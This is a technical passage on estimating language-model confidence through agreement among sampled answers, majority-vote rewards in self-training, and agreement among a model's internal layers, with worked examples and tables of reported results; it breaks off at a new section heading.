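The system first samples $K$ answers at a temperature above zero. Temperature is the same setting used in the correction for overconfident models, and lowering it shifts probability toward the most likely tokens. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so the samples should be identical. Suppose a model gives a one-token answer a probability of 0.8 and the only alternative 0.2. A temperature of 0.5 changes these to 0.94 and 0.06. The samples then agree more often even though the model has no new information, so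 agreement rates measured at different temperatures are not comparable.

The system then discards the working, keeps the final answers and groups those with the same meaning. For numbers and option letters, it only has to standardize the format, so that 26 and 26.00 count as one answer. For free text, a common method uses a second model to judge *entailment*, or whether one statement implies another, and groups two answers if each implies the other. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives "10 cents" and "$0.10" as answers that differ in form but should share a group. Requiring implication in both directions separates vague answers from precise ones, since "Canberra" implies "a city in Australia" but not the reverse.

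Suppose ten samples name the capital of Australia. Four say "Canberra", two say "The capital is Canberra", three say "Sydney" and one says "Melbourne". Grouping by meaning gives a split of 6, 3 and 1, so self-consistency is 0.6. *Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures the spread over all the groups. If $p_c$ is the share of samples in group $c$, then

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c=-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.90.$$

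The entropy is 0 when all ten samples mean the same thing and $\ln 10\approx 2.30$ when they all differ in meaning. Higher entropy should indicate a less reliable answer. Without the grouping, the largest share would be 0.4 and the entropy 1.28, and the difference from the grouped values would come entirely from two ways of saying "Canberra". Grouping does not help when a question has several right answers, because correct samples can still fall into different groups.

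Grouping samples by meaning adds nothing when their wording cannot vary. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) sampled five answers to each of 130 prompts from two GPT-4o models and two Claude 4.5 models. The entropy of the exact answers had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.80, depending on the model, and semantic entropy did no better. The AUROC was 0.66 on multiple-choice questions and 0.68 on school mathematics, but 0.96 on prompts with a formatting rule, such as listing three colours as a JSON array. The 0.96 overstates how useful the signal is, because the researchers grouped those samples by whether they followed the rule, which was also their test of correctness. A system that can run this test has little need for a confidence score.

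### Share, margin or entropy

Self-consistency ignores how the minority votes fall. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, compared it with two alternatives. One is the gap between the largest and second-largest shares. The other divides the entropy by its maximum for the number of distinct answers $m$ and subtracts the result from 1:

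$$1-\frac{H}{\ln m}.$$

The score is 1 if all the samples agree. The four measures treat the same majority differently:

| Split of ten samples | Largest share | Gap to second | Entropy $H$ | Normalised entropy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 6, 4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.23 | 0.24 |

Of the three splits with a majority of six, 6–4 is the most certain by plain entropy but the least certain by the gap and the normalised score. Those two measures fit the earlier argument better, since a leading answer is more credible when the other answers scatter.

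Lyu and colleagues took 40 samples per question at a temperature of 0.4, using 11 models and nine sets of questions on mathematics, multi-step facts, planning and family relationships. The table gives average Brier scores. The last column is for the best other confidence measure they tried with each model, which was P(True) for Codex, stated confidence for the next two, and average token probability for the last two.

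| Model | Largest share | Gap to second | Normalised entropy score | Best other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.159 | 0.175 | 0.179 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.221 | 0.207 | 0.205 | 0.271 |
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0.116 | 0.154 |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.154 | 0.165 | 0.182 | 0.252 |
| Olmo-7B after preference training | 0.268 | 0.259 | 0.253 | 0.523 |

All three measures beat the alternatives, and the differences among them are small. The researchers recommend the gap or the entropy score for models with preference training and the plain share for others. The evidence for this rule is thin because they had only one pair of models that differed in preference training alone. A simple explanation is that the gap and the entropy score are usually lower than the share, and lower values reduce an overconfident model's Brier score even if they rank its answers no better.

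These results seem to contradict those of Tian and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT's stated confidence was better calibrated than agreement among ten samples. The questions probably explain much of the difference. Tian and colleagues asked mostly for facts, and a model that has learned something false can repeat it in every sample. Lyu and colleagues asked questions that take several steps to answer, so samples can go wrong at different steps and reach different answers. In their study, asking for an explanation before the answer also made agreement better calibrated, especially in larger models.

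### What sampling costs

Sampling $K$ answers means generating roughly $K$ times as much text as for a single answer, although a system can generate them in parallel. Grouping free-text answers adds work. Comparing every pair among ten answers in both directions takes 90 entailment judgments, though a system can reduce this by comparing each new answer with only one member of each group.

A small sample also measures agreement imprecisely. With $K$ samples, the standard error of a share $s$ is $\sqrt{s(1-s)/K}$. For a share of 0.6, that is 0.15 with ten samples and 0.08 with 40. If six of ten answers match, the long-run share could therefore plausibly be from about 0.3 to 0.9. Even so, Lyu and colleagues found that three to five samples were much better than one, and the Brier score usually stopped improving after 15 to 20. Some calibration guarantees need only two samples per question.

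Stopping early reduces the number of samples further. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* simulated a rule that stops sampling once a consensus appears. On average, the rule used 19.8 samples instead of 50, a 60% reduction, and left the majority's error rate unchanged. When the model reasoned before answering, the reduction was 82%. It would take at least 26 of the 50 samples to be certain that the rest could not change the winner, so this rule has a small risk of stopping on an answer that would not have won after all 50.

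Extra samples identify the model's favourite answer more reliably, but they don't make that answer correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound for questions with two possible answers. If each of $m$ samples is right with probability $\rho$, the chance that their majority differs from the model's long-run favourite is at most

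$$\exp\bigl(-2m(\rho-\tfrac12)^2\bigr).$$

When $\rho=0.4$, the model's most likely answer is wrong. The majority answer among 100 samples is then wrong at least 86% of the time, and the majority answer among 500 is almost always wrong.

### Errors that a model repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the extreme case, where every sample gives the same wrong answer. They took a model's answer at temperature zero, then drew 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. If the first answer was wrong, they called it a *self-consistent error* when all 16 answers meant the same thing, as tested by two-way entailment, and an inconsistent error otherwise. Sampling at a low temperature makes this agreement more likely. In the earlier example, where a model gives an answer a probability of 0.8, all 15 samples would match it 40% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, but only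 3.5% of the time at a temperature of 1.

The researchers counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and school science questions. Inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models grew. Self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly, so they made up a growing share of all errors. If this trend continues, agreement will miss a larger share of errors as models improve. However, the largest models in the study date from 2024 and the questions were short and factual, so the trend may not hold for newer models that reason at length.

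Next, the researchers tested how well several scores separate right answers from each kind of error. They built question sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and each set included only one kind of error. The table shows the AUROC averaged over four models and both subjects. The probes are small neural networks that predict whether an answer is correct. The researchers trained each one on one subject and tested it on the other.

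| Score | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on the answering model | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probes on the answering model and a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |

On inconsistent errors, semantic entropy was the best of the scores that needed no training, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. On self-consistent errors, its AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54. Most of this drop follows from the definition of self-consistent errors. If every wrong answer has an entropy of zero, a right answer can at best tie with the wrong ones. When a fraction $f$ of the right answers also have an entropy of zero, the AUROC is $f/2$, which cannot exceed 0.5. The measured AUROC could slightly exceed 0.5 only because the researchers drew a fresh set of ten samples to compute the entropy.

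The drops in the other scores are more informative because the definition doesn't guarantee them. They indicate that a repeated error resembles a right answer in the model's token probabilities and self-assessment, and to some extent in its internal activations. The activations still contain some information that the answers lack. Liang and colleagues give the example of a math question on which a small model's samples agree on a wrong answer, even though its internal state is close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

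A second model helps because it often doesn't make the same error. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the question and the first model's answer, and trained a probe on the second model's activations. They then took a weighted average of this probe's score and the score from the first model's probe. Reading an answer takes a single pass through the second model, which is far less computation than generating ten new answers.

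The second model's size mattered more than its family. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, a probe on the model itself had an AUROC of 0.825 on self-consistent errors when trained and tested on the same subject. Adding a 3-billion-parameter model raised this to 0.836 if the model came from the same family and 0.845 if it came from another. Adding a model with about 70 billion parameters raised it to 0.869 or 0.879, depending on the family. With the large model from the same family, the best weighting gave no weight to Qwen2.5-7B's own probe. Much of the gain may therefore come from using a more capable model, and a system that already uses the strongest available model might gain less. Unlike plain agreement, the probes also require labelled answers for training.

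### Agreement on hard questions

Agreement fails completely on self-consistent errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* examined how useful agreement is overall, using 265,000 samples from three sizes of GPT-4.1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. As a course assignment, 53 graduate students wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1. Many questions went to several students, so it was possible to check whether an error recurred under different prompts.

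The study used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well agreement predicts a correct majority. This correlation is 1 when two orderings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Across 12 combinations of model, prompt and test, it was higher on AIME (0.31 to 0.59) than on GPQA (0.20 to 0.38). This fits the earlier argument that agreement on a number, as in AIME, is better evidence than agreement on one of four letters, as in GPQA.

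The study describes these correlations as weak, but they understate the signal somewhat. Correctness takes only two values, so even a score that ranked every right answer above every wrong one could have a correlation below 1. If the majority is right with probability $p$, a correlation $r$ implies

$$\mathrm{AUROC}\le \frac12+\frac{r}{\sqrt{12\,p(1-p)}}.$$

By this formula, the lowest correlation corresponds to an AUROC of at most 0.62 and the highest to at most 0.87. As a signal of correctness, agreement therefore ranged from little better than guessing to potentially quite good.

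The correlation was lowest for the largest model, GPT-4.1, on GPQA. The table shows GPQA results for a system that answers only when at least 80% of the samples agree.

| Model | Average agreement | Error rate if it always answers | Coverage at 80% agreement | Error rate when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning first | 0.79 | 42% | 59% | 28% |
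| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

For GPT-4.1, the threshold removes almost a quarter of the answers and lowers the error rate by only four points. Agreement is high on about 70% of the model's errors. Its expected calibration error is the worst of the group, at 0.41. Sampling noise cannot explain most of these errors, because on 28% of the questions every student who ran GPT-4.1 got a confident wrong result.

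The order of the options accounts for part of the agreement. In a separate test on 48 GPQA questions, the study drew 50 samples with the options in their original order and 50 more in each of two random orders. Reordering lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 50% to 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. The majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of questions for mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models picked option D only about 15% of the time, regardless of its content. The size of the drop is uncertain with so few questions, but the samples were partly agreeing on a position in the list. Shuffling the options between samples would make that preference show up as disagreement.

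No other signal was clearly better than agreement. On 50 GPQA questions, agreement had a correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but the margins of error were too wide to tell which was best. Stated confidence had the lowest area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, at 0.30 compared with 0.44 for agreement. However, a stated confidence could be extracted for only 39 of the 50 questions, and these may have been easier. Averaging each answer's rank on the three signals lowered ECE to 0.13, from 0.30 for agreement alone. Part of this improvement is probably an artefact, because ranks spread evenly from 0 to 1 have a mean of 0.5, which was close to the model's usual accuracy on GPQA.

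The study also simulated a *cascade*, which sends a question to a larger model when a smaller model's samples disagree. At best, the cascade's majority answer was right 36% of the time, compared with 34% when questions were sent to a larger model at random and 40% when GPT-4.1 mini answered every question. The cascade failed because the largest model was no more accurate than the middle one on these questions, so sending it the hard ones didn't help. Agreement was useful for deciding when to stop sampling, but how well it works for routing questions also depends on the next model's accuracy.

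A small check on Claude models gave similar results. With ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average agreement, at 0.94, but its majority answer was correct on 58% of questions, compared with 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Among answers with at least 80% agreement, 36% of Opus's were wrong, compared with 20% of Sonnet's. The gap in accuracy is only two or three questions, so it means little. The correlation between agreement and correctness differed more, at 0.44 for Opus and 0.74 for Sonnet.

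Several features of the study limit how far its numbers apply. GPT-4.1 is an older model that does not reason at length before it answers, and in a direct comparison, just asking mini to reason first reduced its high-agreement error rate from about 39% to 28%. The students' prompts varied, and nobody recorded the exact model versions, although a smaller rerun with known versions again found higher agreement at equal accuracy. Some answer keys are also doubtful. On 6 of the 46 questions that the GPT-4.1 and Claude runs shared, all four models contradicted the key, and on at least one they unanimously chose another option. If the key is wrong on such a question, the study counts a right answer as a confident error. The 48% figure is therefore better read as evidence that high agreement can coexist with a high error rate than as an estimate for current models.

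### Majority vote as a training reward

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually requires questions with known answers. If a model's majority answer is right often enough, it can replace the known answer. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced *test-time reinforcement learning*, in which the model samples many answers to a test question. Each sample earns a reward of 1 if it matches the majority and 0 otherwise, and training makes rewarded answers more likely.

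The gains can be large. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 after training on the test questions without their answers, but on GPQA it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, report an average gain of 20.4 points across 42 pairings of models and tests. Their own version, which also uses the model's confidence and the similarity of the samples' reasoning, gained 21.7 points. Part of the improvement probably comes from learning to finish and format an answer. On the easiest questions in one mathematics test, a smaller Qwen model rose from 26% to 71% while its answers, which were limited to 3,072 tokens, shrank from about 2,300 tokens to 600.

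A wrong majority can still produce mostly correct rewards. At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer was right only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the rewards matched those the true answer would have given. The wrong answers were so scattered that most of them also differed from the wrong majority and correctly earned 0. Rewards are less accurate when many wrong samples agree. If ten samples split 6, 3 and 1, and the answer with three votes is correct, six wrong samples earn 1 and three right ones earn 0, so only one reward in ten is correct.

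Another reason is that a model learns from many questions at once. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that a question's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, because every question in a batch adjusts the same parameters. The effects of correct rewards add up, while errors that push the parameters in unrelated directions cancel out. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the true rewards left the overall direction of the update intact, but reversing the same fraction by a shared rule based on answer length destroyed it. Majority-vote errors behaved like the random ones early in training, although training on true answers still gave better results in the end.

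With longer training, agreement can rise while accuracy falls. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 competition problems, rewarding answers that matched the majority of the model's own samples. For the first 400 to 600 steps, its accuracy on other tests rose about as fast as it did when training used the true answers. Then the reward jumped, accuracy collapsed, and the model began giving nearly the same final answer to every question. Identical answers earn the maximum reward because they always match the majority. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a small model that came to answer "1" to almost everything. Its reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, the share of questions whose answer was 1.

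He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain part of this by looking at one question at a time. If the majority answer has probability $p$, the ideal result of one round of training is

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p},$$

where $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the current model. With $\beta=1$, a share of 0.6 becomes 0.80, then 0.92, then 0.97. Real updates go only part of the way, but in the same direction, and correctness does not appear in the formula. In an experiment with a related reward based on the model's own certainty, He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems separately. On 22 of them, training simply reinforced its initial preference, right or wrong. They also tuned the settings of five such rewards, and nearly every configuration eventually got worse. The most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps.

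This doesn't explain why a model would give the same answer to different questions, or why the number of questions matters. In He and colleagues' experiments, majority-vote training was stable with 128 problems or fewer but failed with 512 or more. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes this to parameters that move all answers the same way, such as a general preference for one number. Parameters specific to one question receive only $1/N$ of the training signal when there are $N$ questions, so each question takes longer to settle on its own answer as $N$ grows. A shared parameter collects the signal from every question and grows at a rate that does not depend on $N$. In Ding's simplified model, collapse begins at roughly

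$$N_c\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared effect, $\delta$ is the size of the random push that starts it, and $G$ is larger when the model starts out less confident. Doubling the shared effect cuts the critical number to about a quarter. In a small neural network, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back, though the theory predicted the outcome of individual runs poorly.

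The two accounts are compatible. Wilson and colleagues describe updates made before the errors align, and they expect majority voting to fail once the errors do align. Training on majority labels helps align them, because each update changes the samples that supply the next labels. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that the majority labels keep getting less accurate before the collapse, and that removing the wrong labels stabilizes training. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a further danger, which is that correct answers can disappear from the samples, after which voting cannot recover them.

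Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. They used a small set of labelled questions to decide when to stop training, took majority labels from the original model instead of the one being trained, and trained only on the easiest third of the problems. Labels from the original model made training much more stable, with similar accuracy. Choosing the problems with the highest initial agreement delayed the collapse and needed no labelled questions. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists further safeguards, such as discarding uncertain majority labels, but notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

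Even successful training of this kind makes agreement less useful as a confidence score. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, accuracy stayed high, but the model converged on a single response to nearly every question. If right and wrong answers are both unanimous, agreement no longer distinguishes them, and its AUROC approaches 0.5. A system that uses agreement to decide when to abstain would need to measure it on samples from the version of the model that preceded this training.

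## Agreement among the layers and experts inside a model

Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, but a single answer already passes through dozens of layers, and anyone who can read the model's internal activations can decode a provisional prediction from each one. If most layers predict the same answer as the final layer, their agreement might serve as a confidence score that takes little extra compute. Many models also contain expert sub-networks, and how a model routes its input among them provides further signals. Most commercial interfaces do not expose activations, so these methods mainly suit open-weight models.

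### Decoding a prediction from an intermediate layer

A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer reads the vector and adds an update to it. If $h^{(0)}$ is the initial vector and $\Delta^{(j)}$ is the update from layer $j$, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

$$h^{(\ell)}=h^{(0)}+\sum_{j=1}^{\ell}\Delta^{(j)}.$$

Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by an *unembedding matrix* $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

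The *logit lens*, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies these last steps to the vector from an earlier layer:

$$p^{(\ell)}=\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{(\ell)})\bigr).$$

Suppose that after layer 20, "True" has a score of 2.0 and "False" has a score of 1.5. If these are the only two options, "True" has a probability of 0.62, so the layer's decoded prediction is "True". If later layers raise the score of "False" to 2.5 and leave the score of "True" unchanged, the model answers "False", and layer 20 disagrees with the final answer.

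The logit lens needs no training, but it can misread a layer. Training fits the unembedding matrix to the last layer's output, and earlier layers may encode the same information in a different form. The *tuned lens*, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore fits a correction for each layer while the model itself stays fixed:

$$p^{(\ell)}=\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h^{(\ell)}+b_\ell)\bigr).$$

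The matrix $A_\ell$ and the constant vector $b_\ell$ bring the decoded probabilities closer to the model's final ones. Because they are fitted to the model's own output rather than the true answer, they could make layers agree more without making that agreement better evidence that the answer is correct.

### Internal consistency

*Internal consistency* is the share of a model's intermediate layers whose decoded prediction matches its final answer. It comes from Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*. For a model with $L$ layers, where $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the prediction decoded from layer $\ell$, the formula is

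$$\mathrm{IC}=\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1}\mathbb{1}\{\hat y^{\ell}=\hat y^{L}\}.$$

A model with 32 layers has 31 intermediate ones. If the final answer is "False" and 24 of the 31 also give "False", internal consistency is 24/31, or about 0.77. This number is not the probability that "False" is correct. On a true-or-false question, a layer that contains no information about the answer still matches the final answer about half the time. If the first 12 layers match only by chance and the other 19 all match, the expected score is (6 + 19)/31, or about 0.81.

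In one example, Xie and colleagues gave Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, a puzzle made of invented rules. It asks whether Polly is amenable, given that Polly is a jompus, every jompus is a tumpus, every tumpus is a yumpus, and no yumpus is amenable. One sampled chain of reasoning followed these rules to the correct answer, "False", with an internal consistency of 0.875. Another used a made-up rule that jompuses are impuses, which are amenable, and reached "True" with a score of 0.656. These scores equal 28/32 and 21/32, so Xie and colleagues seem to have divided by 32 instead of the formula's 31, which makes little difference.

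The experiments covered Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and Mixtral 8×7B. All the questions were true-or-false. BoolQ tests reading comprehension, and CoinFlip asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it. PrOntoQA and ProofWriter both require three steps of deduction, but PrOntoQA uses invented concepts and ProofWriter uses real ones. *Chain-of-thought prompting* had the models reason in writing before they answered.

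Some layers favoured one answer whatever the question was. On PrOntoQA, the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B always gave "True" a probability above 90%. Without a correction, it would agree with the model's final answer only when that answer was "True". The researchers therefore counted a layer's prediction as "True" only if its probability of "True" was at or above that layer's median across all the questions. If the median is 95%, a question with a probability of 93% counts as "False".

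This balancing works without an answer key, but it requires a batch of questions of which about half are true. A system that receives questions one at a time would have to set the medians in advance, and its judgments could be wrong if the mix of questions changed.

On average across the models and tasks, wrong answers had lower internal consistency than right ones, and accuracy rose with internal consistency. Chain-of-thought prompting improved accuracy but lowered internal consistency, so a threshold set for direct answers would reject too many chain-of-thought answers.

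Xie and colleagues suggest that the later layers do not fully use the information computed in the middle layers. Near the end of the reasoning, probes trained on Llama-2-7B's activations differed in how well they could identify the correct answer from the middle and later layers. Attention to the question and the reasoning steps was strongest in the middle layers, while the parts of the network that most favoured the final answer were concentrated in later ones. These correlations show where a conflict could arise but not what causes it.

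The researchers then combined internal consistency with self-consistency, the majority vote among samples. They sampled 40 chains of reasoning per question, added up the internal consistency of the chains that reached each answer, and returned the answer with the largest total. With the two scores from the Polly example, "False" would need at least 18 of the 40 votes to win, because 18 × 0.875 = 15.75 and 22 × 0.656 = 14.43. Weights that differ this much overturn only fairly close votes, which limits how much the method can improve on a plain majority vote.

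The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on the four tasks with chain-of-thought prompts. Before measuring accuracy, the researchers adjusted the models' predictions so that half were "True" and half "False". For the fourth column, they weighted each vote by the gap between the final layer's two most probable tokens.

| Model | One answer at temperature zero | Majority of 40 | Weighted by token gap | Weighted by internal consistency |
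|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60.6 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 62.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 67.9 | 68.9 | 69.9 | 70.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.2 | 74.6 | 74.9 | 76.1 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 76.8 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 80.6 |

The paper's headline result is that the weighted vote scores 1.8 to 4.9 points higher than a single answer. For three of the four models, about two thirds or more of that gain comes from taking a majority vote over 40 answers. Using the layers to weight the votes adds 0.6 to 1.7 points.

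With prompts that split each question into simpler ones, the gain was only 0.1 to 1.2 points, and the token gap, which uses only the last layer, did slightly better than internal consistency for three of the four models. This evidence suggests that counting the layers improves a majority vote a little, but it's unclear how much of that improvement requires using the earlier layers.

Giving every layer the same weight may waste information. When Xie and colleagues learned a weight for each layer from 500 held-out questions, the gain over the majority vote rose to between 1.3 and 3.6 points across both kinds of prompt. Weights learned on PrOntoQA worked almost as well on the other tasks. However, this version needs labelled answers, so it loses one of the main advantages of the original, which works without them.

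### When a model settles on its answer

Internal consistency would be a strong signal if wrong answers usually formed later than right ones, since fewer layers would then match them. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, tested this with tuned lenses on five models and 11 multiple-choice datasets. They measured *prediction depth*, the layer at which the model's top option becomes the final one and stops changing. If the depth is $d$, every layer from $d$ onward matches the final answer, so

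$$\mathrm{IC}\ge\frac{L-d}{L-1}.$$

If a 32-layer model predicts the same option from layer 20 onward, its internal consistency is at least 12/31, or 0.39. The score is higher if any earlier layers also predicted that option.

The probability of the chosen option stayed low for many layers and then jumped, at about the same depth for right and wrong answers. After the jump, it was somewhat lower for wrong answers, but that difference is already visible in the final token probability.

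Wrong answers tended to settle at slightly later layers than right ones. Kim and colleagues calculated 85 correlations between prediction depth and error, one for each combination of model and dataset version. In their table, 81 (95%) are positive and 58 (68%) are below 0.3, although the paper's text gives 97% and 80%. The highest is 0.484. If depths were normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers, and half of the answers were wrong, a correlation of 0.3 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.67, and the highest to about 0.78. The signal is therefore typically weak, and its strength varies greatly between datasets.

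Kim and colleagues also suggest that the difference in depth may grow as models become more capable. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, the difference was larger on datasets where the model was more accurate. The two largest models showed no significant trend, which makes it hard to generalize from easier datasets to more capable models.

These results do not directly contradict those of Xie and colleagues, whose models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Models in the later study answered with a single option letter. A faulty chain of reasoning may create a conflict between layers that a directly recalled mistake does not. The two scores also measure different things, because prediction depth ignores any agreement before the last change in the predicted answer. Still, layer agreement will probably be less useful on short factual questions than the results on deduction suggest.

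### What a trained classifier finds in the layers

A plain count of layers treats a layer that puts "True" barely ahead the same as one that gives it 99%. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, used more of the lens's output to train classifiers that predict whether an answer is right. The inputs for each layer were the entropy of the decoded probabilities, the rank and log-probability of the token the model chose, and whether that token was among the most likely ones.

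Across six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, these classifiers had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 on trivia questions and 0.71 to 0.94 on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions. The models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.63 on MMLU. Its highest AUROC on trivia was 0.78, for Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.79 for the classifier. The tuned lens did no better than the logit lens in any of the six comparisons that included both, which suggests that its correction makes the layers easier to read without adding information about correctness.

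Classifiers that used every layer except the last did better than classifiers that used only the last, which is some evidence that the intermediate layers contain useful information missing from the output. But the first group also received many more measurements, and a trained classifier may learn which kinds of question a model gets wrong instead of measuring agreement. The full classifier's most important measurements on trivia came from the final layer.

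Another measure compares the decoded prediction just before and just after each layer's *feed-forward network*, the part that processes each token separately. The size of the change partly reflects how much stored knowledge the network contributes. Classifiers that used this measure had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.77 on trivia, but only about 0.54 to 0.56 on the multiple-choice questions in MMLU. A signal of recalled knowledge seems to help little in judging which of several given options is right.

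Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, studied a simpler score in Llama-3.2-1B, based on how closely a layer's vector aligns with the output vector of that layer's most likely token. On school mathematics, the score already differed between right and wrong answers two layers before the end, and the difference was greatest at the last layer.

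Liang and colleagues tested whether these internal measurements add anything to agreement among samples. They trained probes on four sets of measurements, each adding to the one before. The first set described the model's answer and 20 further samples. The second added token probabilities, the third added hidden states (the vectors in the residual stream), and the fourth added the separate updates from attention and feed-forward parts. The table shows the probes' AUROC for two models. PopQA asks for facts about entities of varying popularity.

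| Model and test | Sampled answers | Plus token probabilities | Plus hidden states | Plus separate updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.871 | 0.884 | 0.908 | 0.910 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, PopQA | 0.922 | 0.929 | 0.965 | 0.960 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MMLU | 0.796 | 0.803 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.882 | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.900 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, PopQA | 0.893 | 0.899 | 0.907 | 0.913 |
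| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MMLU | 0.768 | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.775 |

Most of the useful information was already in the sampled answers. The largest gain was 0.043, on PopQA with Qwen, and the gains on MMLU were about 0.01 or less. In one row, the last set of measurements lowered the score slightly. More detailed measurements cannot in principle contain less information, but a probe has to learn how to use them.

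For Qwen, hidden states helped most with confident errors, which are the hardest to catch by checking whether samples agree. Since every set included the 20 samples, the study does not show whether measurements from a single run could replace them. The small gains in the table might therefore understate how much the layers would help a system that cannot draw repeated samples.

### Why layers are not independent witnesses

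In Xie and colleagues' example, 21 of 32 layers supported the wrong answer about Polly. If each layer were independently right 70% of the time, a vote of 21 to 11 would raise the odds that this answer was right from even to $(7/3)^{10}$ to 1, a probability of 99.98%. But layers are not independent, for several reasons.

Each layer adds to the vector that the previous one produced, so it starts from the earlier layers' result. Suppose that after layer 20 the score for "True" leads the score for "False" by 3, before the final rescaling. If each later layer changes the lead by at most 0.2, the lead after layer 31 is still at least 0.8. All 12 layers from 20 to 31 therefore decode to "True", whatever the last 11 computed. Their agreement shows that nothing reversed the answer, but it does not amount to 12 separate judgements because, as in the earlier copying example, the later layers started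 with a copy of the answer.

Layers also share the same evidence. In the Polly example, every layer processed text that already contained the made-up rule, so even layers that worked separately would have tended to reach "True". Sampling another chain of reasoning can remove that false premise, but reading more layers of the same run cannot. This is one reason internal consistency works better as a weight on sampled answers than as a replacement for them.

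Finally, the logit lens applies the same unembedding matrix to every layer, so a general bias toward one token can appear in many layers at once. Balancing each layer separately removes only the average bias across the batch. If a question triggers this bias more strongly than usual, the layers can still agree for a reason unrelated to the answer.

A high score is therefore best read as a sign that the answer formed early and did not change. This can happen because the answer is right or because the model has firmly learned something false, as with the self-consistent errors that recur in every sample. Kim and colleagues found that right and wrong answers settle at similar depths, which fits this interpretation.

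### How a router chooses experts

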